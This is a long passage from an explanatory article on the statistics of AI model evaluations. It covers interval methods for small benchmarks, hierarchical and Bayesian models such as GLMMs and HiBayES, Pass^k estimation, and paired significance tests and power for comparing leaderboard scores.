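Bowyer and colleagues tested five interval methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each of the 80,000 datasets, they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy.

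On small datasets, the usual interval and the bootstrap had coverage well below their stated levels. In an exact calculation over the same range of accuracies, the usual 95% interval has an average coverage of about 50% with 3 questions, 77% with 10, 87% with 30 and 92% with 100. The Wilson interval and the credible interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated level at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

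This design favors the credible interval because the true accuracies are drawn from the same uniform prior used to compute it, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true accuracies concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, but still used a uniform prior to compute the intervals. The credible intervals became too wide on the smallest datasets, but this problem faded quickly as questions were added.

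"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests of that size, instead of intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). It treats CLT intervals as acceptable for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but not preferable even there, since the alternatives are as easy to compute and perform no worse. Even a large benchmark can have small categories. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three, so a score for one category needs a small-sample method.

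None of the formulas above accounts for groups of related questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of five questions, even clustered standard errors gave poor coverage on small datasets. Only a simple multilevel Bayesian model, with a separate accuracy for each group, had good coverage at every dataset size tested.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, an open-source Python package. It covers 15 to 100 questions and three kinds of score: right or wrong, partial credit between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo simulated 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and size. The results for nominal 95% intervals were:

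| Method | Coverage, 15 questions | Coverage, all sizes | Coverage, worst case | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The bootstrap does no better than the usual interval and fails in the same way. If all 15 answers are wrong, every resample scores zero and the interval has no width. At a true pass rate of 2%, all 15 answers are wrong in 74% of samples.

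Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions, but the evidence for this advice is weaker as the number of questions approaches 100. Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the bootstrap does worst. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap intervals' coverage was 85.5% with 15 questions, 93.6% with 50 and 94.9% with 80. Extreme rates still matter, because leading models score close to 100% on many tests and safety evaluators hope for failure rates close to zero.

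For right-or-wrong scores, evalstats uses the Wilson interval. Jeffreys did about as well, but Arawjo chose Wilson to keep the package's methods frequentist where possible. Wilson's formula doesn't apply to partial credit or ratings. For those, evalstats computes an interval on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converts its ends back, which keeps them within the range of possible scores. This interval uses the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve to allow for a poorly known standard deviation. With 15 questions, this method's coverage was 95.4% for partial credit and 96.1% for ratings, compared with 86.2% and 92.1% for the bootstrap.

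Both studies find that the usual interval and the bootstrap are too narrow on small tests, that Wilson is reliable and that Clopper-Pearson is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues consider tests with as few as 3 questions, while evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15. Arawjo describes that minimum as only loosely based on the simulations. It reflects two problems: it is hard to control false positives on tiny samples without losing the ability to detect real differences, and corrections for LLM judges perform poorly when there are few human labels. Wilson intervals on very small tests are too wide to be of much use (three right answers out of three give 44% to 100%), although their coverage does not suddenly collapse below 15 questions.

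They also disagree about Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues favor them because they extend easily to grouped questions and to scores that are not simple averages. In Arawjo's simulations, a Bayesian interval for independent questions matched Wilson's on average, but its worst-case coverage was 81%, against Wilson's 91%. For example, suppose the true pass rate is 2% and a model passes 2 of 30 questions. Wilson's interval starts at 1.8% and includes the true rate, while a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior starts at 2.04% and misses it. With 30 questions at that pass rate, Wilson's coverage is 98% and the Bayesian interval's is 88%.

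### What the prior changes

The influence of a prior depends on how many questions it is worth. Beta(1, 1) counts as two questions, Beta(10, 10) as 20 and Beta(100, 20) as 120. Here are the credible intervals for a model that scores 80%:

| Prior | What it expects | 16 correct out of 20 | 160 correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | Nothing in particular | 58% to 92% | 74% to 85% |
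| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | Slightly more extreme accuracies | 59% to 93% | 74% to 85% |
| Beta(10, 10) | An accuracy around 50% | 50% to 79% | 72% to 83% |
| Beta(100, 20) | An accuracy around 83% | 76% to 89% | 77% to 85% |

With 20 questions, the prior Beta(10, 10) has as much weight as the data, and the interval excludes the observed score of 80%. Beta(100, 20) produces an interval 13 points wide, compared with 34 for the uniform prior, but nearly all of the extra precision comes from the prior. Using this prior may be justified if an earlier version of the model scored 83% on similar questions, but readers can judge this only if the evaluator states the prior. With 200 questions, the four intervals are much closer to each other.

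Results with no failures are an exception, because they contain so little information about how small the failure rate is. After 50 trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% credible interval is 7.0% with the uniform prior and about 4.9% with the Jeffreys prior. After 200, the upper limits are 1.8% and about 1.2%, so the uniform prior's is still almost 50% higher.

### The price of guaranteed coverage

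Clopper-Pearson is the only method here that guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, but its intervals are wider. Thulin (2013) showed in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that they are wider than Wilson or Jeffreys intervals by about $1/N$ on average, almost regardless of the true accuracy. That is about 3 percentage points with 30 questions and 0.2 points with 500. An interval 5 points wide takes about 40 more questions with Clopper-Pearson than with Jeffreys, or about 1,020 instead of 980 at an accuracy of 80%.

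The approximate methods can fall short of 95% coverage even on fairly large tests. With 250 questions and true accuracies between 1% and 99%, Thulin found a minimum coverage of about 93% for Wilson and 88% for Jeffreys. Coverage is usually lowest near the ends of that range. An evaluator could widen the approximate intervals until their coverage never falls below 95%, but they then generally need more data than Clopper-Pearson to reach the same width.

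For an ordinary benchmark score, the Wilson interval is a better choice than an exact interval, because its coverage falls only slightly short of the stated level and the exact interval is wider. For a claim that a model's failure rate is below a safety limit, the exact interval is better because its coverage is guaranteed, even though it needs a few dozen more trials. An overconfident interval could lead to the release of a dangerous model, and the true failure rate is likely to be near zero, where approximate intervals are least reliable.

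## What does a statistical model of questions and tasks add?

The formulas for a single score treat all questions as interchangeable. A statistical model of the whole evaluation instead gives each question a difficulty and each AI model an ability, and estimates them together from the full table of right and wrong answers. This can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy and show which questions are unusually hard. But the statistical model relies on extra assumptions, which may be false.

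### Ability minus difficulty

The usual choice is a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM). If $p_{mi}$ is the probability that AI model $m$ solves question $i$, a simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Normal}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. It is 0 at a probability of 50% and can take any value, so no combination of ability and difficulty predicts a probability outside 0% to 100%. On the right, $\theta_m$ is the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. Difficulties follow a bell curve across the population of questions, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed numbers (the abilities) with random draws (the difficulties). Exam designers use almost the same equation, which they call the Rasch model.

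Take an AI model with ability 2 and a benchmark with $\sigma = 2$. The AI model solves a question of average difficulty 88% of the time, a question one standard deviation harder 50% of the time, and one that much easier 98% of the time. Its generalized accuracy is the average over the whole bell curve:

$$\text{generalized accuracy} = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b)}}\;\frac{e^{-b^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;db.$$

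That comes to about 78%. It is lower than 88% because hard questions cost the AI model more than easy ones gain it.

To get an interval, the software finds combinations of ability and spread that fit the observed answers, computes this integral for each one, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. If $\sigma$ were known to be 2 and the interval for ability ran from 1.7 to 2.3, the interval for generalized accuracy would run from 74% to 81%.

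An evaluator cannot separate ability from spread using only one answer per question from one AI model. The evaluator needs either repeated answers to each question or results from several AI models on the same test.

### Partial pooling

Suppose an AI model scores 50% on a category with ten questions. Its accuracy on the benchmark's other categories averages 80%, and true accuracies differ between categories with a standard deviation of 10 points. Reporting 50% relies entirely on ten answers, and reporting 80% ignores them. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two. In the simplest case, the category's own score gets the weight

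$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between categories and $s$ is the standard error of the category's score. Here $s$ is 15.8 points, so the weight is 0.29 and the estimate is 71%. With 500 questions in the category, the weight would be 0.95 and the estimate 51%. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*.

A GLMM does this for every question's difficulty, and can do it for categories too. Doing it for categories helps when they resemble each other. But if the ten questions test a skill that the AI model really lacks, 71% is a worse estimate than 50%.

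### NIST's analysis of 22 models

Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to the answers of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which has general-knowledge questions in many languages. NIST's chart for GPQA-Diamond compares three ways of estimating generalized accuracy. All three give similar scores, but a simple average gives the widest intervals, averaging several trials per question gives narrower ones, and the GLMM gives the narrowest.

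The GLMM's additional precision comes from its assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine, so that precision is real only if the assumptions are roughly right. NIST's results on real and simulated data likewise favor GLMMs when the statistical model is well specified.

The difficulty estimates are useful regardless of how the statistical model affects the intervals. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels barely predicted which questions were hard for the models. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level each had a median estimated difficulty near zero, the benchmark average. NIST offers two explanations, which can both be true. Different questions may be hard for people and for language models, and the labels may be wrong even for people. Difficulty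 estimates can also help reviewers find questions that may be faulty.

### HiBayES and agent tasks

Agent evaluations have more layers than exams and often much less data, because one attempt at a task can be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Attempts are grouped into tasks, tasks into subdomains, and subdomains into domains. The values at each level come from a distribution centered on the level above, so a result on one coding benchmark also informs the estimate for another. HiBayES is Bayesian, so the evaluator gives every unknown quantity a prior, and the software draws thousands of samples from the posterior.

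One worked example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models, with about ten attempts per task in each set-up, and varied how much reasoning two of them (o1 and o3-mini) could do. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed. To allow for this, one version of the statistical model gives each task its own success probability:

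$$p_{\text{task}} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\varphi\,\mu,\; \varphi(1-\mu)\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the success rate predicted from the AI model, the difficulty level, the reasoning effort and the task. A large $\varphi$ keeps the task's probability close to $\mu$, and a $\varphi$ below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. This version scored better than one without the Beta distribution on WAIC, a standard estimate of how well a statistical model will predict new data. More reasoning improved o3-mini's results at all three difficulty levels. It also improved o1's results on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones.

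The example is a weak test of the claim about fewer than 20 data points, because it has about ten attempts per task but 11,650 in total. *HiBayES* also doesn't simulate coverage on tiny datasets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's simulations of grouped questions, which favored a multilevel Bayesian model, provide better support.

Adding layers to the model does not always improve the fit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applies HiBayES to cybersecurity tasks. The best version of the model nested tasks within benchmarks, and adding a layer that grouped benchmarks into domains made the fit slightly worse.

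### One score for several benchmarks

Developers often average several benchmarks into one number. If benchmark $j$ has weight $w_j$ and standard error $\text{SE}_j$, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the weighted average is

$$\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\text{SE}_j^2}.$$

Small benchmarks can therefore account for most of the uncertainty in an average score. If three benchmarks have 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions, with equal weights and scores of 50%, the smallest has under 1% of the questions but contributes 97% of the average's variance.

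The same reasoning gives a credible interval for an AI model's average accuracy across tasks. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) assume that each AI model's accuracies on different tasks come from its own Beta distribution, which they estimate from the data. They then repeatedly draw an accuracy for every task from the posterior and average the draws. The middle 95% of these averages is a 95% credible interval.

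They compared this with the bootstrap on VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, using simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. The top model averaged 68.0%. Its 83.4% interval (a level chosen to make overlaps between models easier to interpret) was 67.8% to 68.1% with the bootstrap and 67.7% to 68.2% with the hierarchical model. Partial pooling had little effect because each task had between 711 and 73,728 test items.

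Those intervals describe performance on the 19 tasks. A claim about which AI model is the better agent in general also depends on the choice of benchmarks and of agent programs, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, add terms for these to the log-odds equation. For one benchmark, they define the reliability of a ranking of AI models as

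$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\pi^2/3}{n_i n_a}}.$$

The numerator is the variance in ability between AI models. In the denominator, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ measures how much the models' relative strengths shift from task to task, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measures how much they shift between agent programs, and $\pi^2/3$ is the residual variance of a yes-or-no outcome on the log-odds scale. Adding tasks ($n_i$) shrinks two of these terms but does not change $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. The nine benchmarks studied in most detail had only two or three agent programs each, and even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 on any of them. Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

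Hardy and colleagues also checked their ability estimates against four outside benchmarks. The estimates agreed with the outside rankings better than plain averages did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 AI models, and none of the four improvements is statistically clear on its own, though all four favor the estimates. Plain averages were at a disadvantage because many AI models had not been tested on every benchmark or with every agent program, and a plain average does not adjust for which results are missing.

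### Few trials, many repetitions

Some users need to know how often an AI model would succeed several times in a row. $\text{Pass}^k$ is the probability that it solves a random question in all of $k$ attempts, and it depends on both accuracy and how success probabilities vary across questions. An AI model that solves every question 80% of the time has a $\text{Pass}^5$ of 33%. If the success probabilities follow a Beta(4, 1) distribution across questions, which also averages 80%, $\text{Pass}^5$ is 44%. With Beta(0.4, 0.1), which has the same average but where most questions are nearly always or nearly never solved, it is 68%.

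The obvious estimate raises each question's observed success rate to the power $k$, which is too optimistic. A question with a true success rate of 80% passes five trials out of five a third of the time, and the estimate then treats 60 successes in a row as certain. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to the counts for all questions together. With one Beta distribution,

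$$\text{Pass}^k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i},$$

so one fit gives an answer for any $k$, including values larger than the number of trials.

They tested this on 104 model-benchmark pairs, each with 80 recorded trials per question. When they used ten of those trials per question to predict $\text{Pass}^{60}$, their average error was 4.9 points, compared with 11.9 for the obvious estimate, which needed about 30 trials to match that accuracy. One Beta distribution was enough in 95% of the fits. When the evaluator already has at least $k$ trials per question, it is more accurate to count directly, by calculating the share of all possible sets of $k$ trials in which every trial succeeded.

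The method also gives confidence intervals. For 20 AI models on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, all 60 intervals (three measures per model) contained the value from the full 80 trials. This is weaker evidence of good coverage than it sounds, because the intervals were checked against values from the same 30 problems but were wide enough to allow for a different choice of problems, averaging 25 to 30 points.

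### Objections

The priors in a hierarchical model can decide the result. Longjohn and colleagues simulate a case in which model B is truly better than model A by 2.5 points on a 200-question task and equal on two much larger ones. The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero. Their hierarchical model correctly favors B, but its priors carry as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and already place B at 52.5% and A at 50%. If both models get the same prior centered on 50%, the interval again includes zero, running from about −1 to almost +1 point.

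A prior can also be too strong even if it favors no model. In another *HiBayES* example, the prior puts the typical difference between domains at about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding and reasoning results differed by about 1.8. The data included thousands of questions, which was enough to override the prior. With ten questions per domain and a spread of 0.1, the statistical model would give a domain's own score a weight of about 2%, and most of the difference would disappear.

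Luettgau and colleagues reply that stating a prior explicitly lets others criticize it, and they recommend simulating scores from the prior before fitting the model to see whether they are plausible. Refitting with several reasonable priors is a more direct test of whether the conclusion depends on the prior. If it does, the data alone are not enough to establish the conclusion.

A misspecified model is harder to fix. Success rates often cluster near 0 and 1, as in the coding test by Zhou and colleagues, so a statistical model in which most questions are of middling difficulty will fit badly. Plotting simulated results beside the real ones can reveal this, but it may not reveal an error that matters only in extrapolation. If 10% of tasks have broken tests, an AI model can never solve more than 90% of them, but a fitted Beta distribution implies that the AI model would solve nearly all of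 them given enough attempts.

Computation is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Each fit took Tironi and colleagues at most 1.4 seconds, far less time than running an agent again. Larger Bayesian models need more care. HiBayES runs four sampling chains and checks that they agree, which tests whether the sampling has converged but not whether the model suits the data.

The results are also harder to explain than a percentage. Most readers can't interpret "ability 2.0" until the evaluator converts it to an accuracy, and even specialists can misread the intervals. Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent when one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. Two models tested on five questions each could easily meet that condition because both intervals would be so wide.

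For large benchmarks, the simple formula often gives the same answer. In the coding and reasoning example, HiBayES estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 44% to 49% on 1,257 coding questions and 83% to 85% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The usual 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. The paper's charts make the usual method look overconfident because they plot one standard error beside a 95% credible interval. Pooling all the questions would give a misleading overall score of 78%, because most of them test reasoning. Averaging the two domain scores instead gives about 65%, the same midpoint HiBayES finds.

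GLMMs are hard to fit to small samples, as Arawjo notes, so simple formulas such as Wilson's remain the practical choice for them. The case for a statistical model is strongest when an evaluation has many small, related groups, or when different AI models were given different parts of the test.

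## When is one model's score really higher than another's?

Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 385 of the same 500. A leads by 3 points, 80% to 77%. The 95% interval for A's generalized accuracy runs from 76.5% to 83.5%, and B's runs from 73.3% to 80.7%. The intervals overlap, so many readers would conclude that the models are tied.

Overlap is the wrong thing to check, because each interval describes the uncertainty in one score and the claim is about the difference between two. If the noise in the two scores were independent, their variances would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be

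$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}=\sqrt{1.79^2+1.88^2}=2.6 \text{ points}.$$

A lead of 5.1 points would then be significant, but the two intervals would overlap until the lead reached 7.2 points. If analysts required a gap between the intervals, they would get false positives about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%, but they would miss many real differences. Intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference, but overlap alone doesn't show whether the difference is significant. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars by eye among the common practices that don't answer the question.

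### Comparing question by question

With a standard error of 2.6 points, A's lead is only 1.2 standard errors (z = 1.2, p = 0.25). But both models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores, and much of that noise cancels in the difference. A *paired* analysis takes advantage of this. It needs to know which questions each model got right:

| | B right | B wrong |
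|---|---|---|
| A right | 355 | 45 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

On each question, the difference between the scores is +1, −1 or 0. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only A got right and $c$ the number that only B got right. The variance of the difference on one question is

$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B]=\operatorname{Var}[A]+\operatorname{Var}[B]-2\operatorname{Cov}[A,B]=\frac{b+c}{N}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2.$$

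The variance here is 0.150 − 0.001 = 0.149. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so z rises to 1.7 and the p-value falls to 0.08. The 95% interval for A's lead is −0.4 to 6.4 points. A's lead is still not significant, but the evidence for it is much stronger than in the unpaired analysis of the same answers.

Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since even unrelated models tend to do worse on the same questions. In this example, the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.56. Readers who have only the two accuracies can't calculate the paired standard error, so Miller asks developers to publish the difference, its standard error and the correlation. If the questions come in groups, the clustered formula for one score also works for a comparison, with each question's score replaced by the difference between the two models' scores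 on that question.

Miller uses two fictional models to show how accounting for statistical uncertainty can change a conclusion. Dreadnought beats Galleon by about 3 points on each of two benchmarks, and Galleon wins by 2.5 points on a third. Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks, but Galleon's lead on the third, which has 5,000 questions, is the only statistically significant difference.

### McNemar's test

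The 425 questions on which A and B had the same result contribute nothing to the gap. *McNemar's test*, published in 1947, therefore uses only the other 75. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{15}{\sqrt{75}}=1.73,$$

which gives a p-value of 0.08, as before. Wang shows that the paired standard error, a bootstrap over questions and this coin-toss calculation all give nearly the same answer on large samples.

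The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25. The exact test tends to give high p-values, such as 0.11 for a split of 45 to 30. Arawjo recommends a compromise, the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.08 for the same split.

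The choice of test version rarely matters unless the p-value is close to the 0.05 threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares the open models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Only Gemma was right on 295 questions, and only Llama was right on 249. The p-value is 0.049 with the bell curve and 0.054 with the exact test, so an analyst who picks the version after seeing both can choose whether the difference counts as significant. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, every version had a false positive rate within about one percentage point of 5%, but the exact test detected real differences slightly less often (76% of the time, against 79% for mid-p).

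McNemar's test works only when each answer is marked right or wrong. If answers can earn partial credit, the evaluator can compute the standard error directly from the 500 differences between the two models' scores on each question, or resample the questions while keeping both models' scores on each question together.

### How many questions does a comparison need?

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If A's true lead over B is 3 points and the standard error is 1.7, a test on 500 questions will find a significant difference only about 41% of the time, compared with the usual target of 80%.

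To reach 80%, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors. The first 1.96 of these is the threshold for significance. The other 0.84 is a margin for bad luck, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. Setting the true difference $\delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of questions gives

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\operatorname{Var}[A-B]}{\delta^2}.$$

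Detecting a 3-point difference between these models takes about 1,300 shared questions (7.85 × 0.149 / 0.03²). If each model answered a separate set of questions, the variance would be 0.337 and each model would need about 2,900 questions.

An evaluator who can't add questions can turn the formula around and compute the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true gap that the test would detect 80% of the time. It depends on how often the two models disagree:

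| Shared questions | Disagree on 5% | Disagree on 15% | Disagree on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.3 points | 7.5 points | 10.6 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equally good, because the test may be too small to detect the difference between them. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of 268 questions for research agents, reports 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.4% for Gemini Flash, with a McNemar p-value of 0.24, but a test of this size would usually miss a gap of 2 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, says that a finding of no significant difference between its frame-selection methods on 200 questions "establishes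 very little".

*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, applies the calculation to its own leaderboard. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the 322 test items. At a stricter significance threshold of 1%, the minimum detectable difference is 3.6 points, which is larger than the biggest gap among the five, 2.8 points. The gap between two systems can't exceed the share of items on which they disagree, so to lead by 3.6 points, one system would have to be right on all of the dozen or so items where they disagree.

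Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The correct number for that example is about 730, because of an arithmetic error in the paper. If each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, as the example assumes, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9. The example's assumption of no prediction noise matters much more. If each model gives one sampled answer per question, marked right or wrong, the requirement rises to about 3,600 questions. With ten answers per question, it falls to about 1,000.

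### Measuring every pair of models

Planning a comparison requires a guess at the paired variance before the results exist. Wang looked for a general pattern by computing it for every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all, and keeping the pairs whose scores were reasonably close. On most benchmarks the noise was predictable from accuracy alone:

$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B]\approx \operatorname{Var}[A]=\bar p(1-\bar p), \qquad \text{SE}_{A-B}\approx\text{SE}_A.$$

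With pairing, the standard error of the difference is roughly the standard error of one model's score, whereas without pairing it would be 1.4 times as large. This rule assumes a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. For A and B above, it predicts 1.8 points, and the true figure is 1.7.

Wang explains the pattern by assuming that two equally good AI models have the same probability of solving any given question, and that these probabilities follow a Beta($\bar p$, $1-\bar p$) distribution across questions, with many close to 0 or 1. Each AI model then has a prediction variance of $\bar p(1-\bar p)/2$. Differences in question difficulty cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and the two prediction variances add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held on the coding benchmark CRUXEval at a low temperature, where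 most of the noise came from the choice of questions.

The rule is less accurate on multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance, because the noise there is closer to the unpaired level. It also overstates the noise for closely related models. In Kotawala's data, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b disagree on only 52 of 12,032 questions, so the standard error of their difference is 0.06 points, while the rule predicts 0.42. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and the analysis does not adjust for grouped questions. The rule is good enough for judging a published gap when only accuracies are available, but it is better to compute the standard error directly when the models' answers to each question are available.

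### Why repeated answers help more in a comparison

For a single score, extra runs do little, because most of the noise usually comes from the choice of questions. In a comparison, pairing removes much of that noise but leaves the prediction noise, since two models' random variations on the same question are independent:

$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B]=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]-\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[B]\big]}_{\text{paired data variance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]+\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[B]\big]}_{\text{paired prediction variance}}.$$

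Suppose each of two models has a data variance of 0.12 and a prediction variance of 0.04, and their success probabilities on individual questions have a correlation of 0.9. The paired data variance is then 0.024, and the paired prediction variance is 0.08. Sampling five answers per question instead of one would narrow the interval for a single score by 11% and the interval for the difference by 38%.

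Wang found that this is the typical situation: paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was usually less than half the prediction part. Wang also works out what each technique gains on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, for typical pairs of models that score about 50%:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
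|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, repeated answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, repeated answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column shows the smallest observed gap that is statistically significant. A true gap must be about 1.4 times that size for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

A second example compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by task gave z = 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5.

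The average of five answers to a question still contains a fifth of the prediction variance, so an evaluator who doesn't subtract it will overestimate the data variance. When Wang skipped this correction in a test with five answers per question on MATH500, the typical error in the paired data variance was about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Averaging also makes it possible to detect differences too small to matter. If A solves every question 60% of the time and B 61%, enough repeats will make the difference statistically significant, so the evaluator needs a separate standard for how large a difference matters. Average accuracy may also not be the right measure. Wang imagines a model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a reliable checker can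 pick out correct answers, as with formal proofs, the first model will eventually solve every problem with repeated attempts, while the second will still solve only half.

### How many leaderboard gaps hold up?

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the calculation takes the displayed gap as the true one and works out how many questions a paired test would need to detect it with 80% power. If the benchmark has fewer questions than that, Kotawala calls the gap unresolved. The first dataset covers five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which makes 40 comparisons. Before any correction for testing many pairs, the results were:

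| Gap between the two models | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 11 |

"Unresolved" is a broader category than "not significant". A gap counts as resolved only if z is at least 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, the measure adds no information to the p-value. On MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten were unresolved. Three of those were not significant, but the fourth had a p-value of 0.007, which most analysts would accept as significant.

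The size of a gap between two models' scores doesn't reliably show whether the gap is real. On MMLU-Pro, the second- and third-placed models were 1.7 points apart and disagreed on 360 questions, so about 780 questions would have been enough to detect the gap. The fifth- and sixth-placed models were 1.9 points apart but disagreed on 3,134 questions, so detecting that gap would take about 5,800. A leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show this difference, because the noise in a gap depends on how often the two models disagree.

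When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six. One of the two added gaps was a 6.6-point lead that came largely from a few subjects. This adjustment is debatable because subjects that every edition of a test would cover are not clusters under Anthropic's rule, and 14 clusters is very few. Kotawala presents it as a sensitivity check.

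The leaderboard models are fairly old. In May 2026, Kotawala also tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and kept the 1,350 that all four completed without an error. Two of the three gaps between models with adjacent scores were resolved, but the 2.8-point gap between Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 was not.

### Comparisons on small tests

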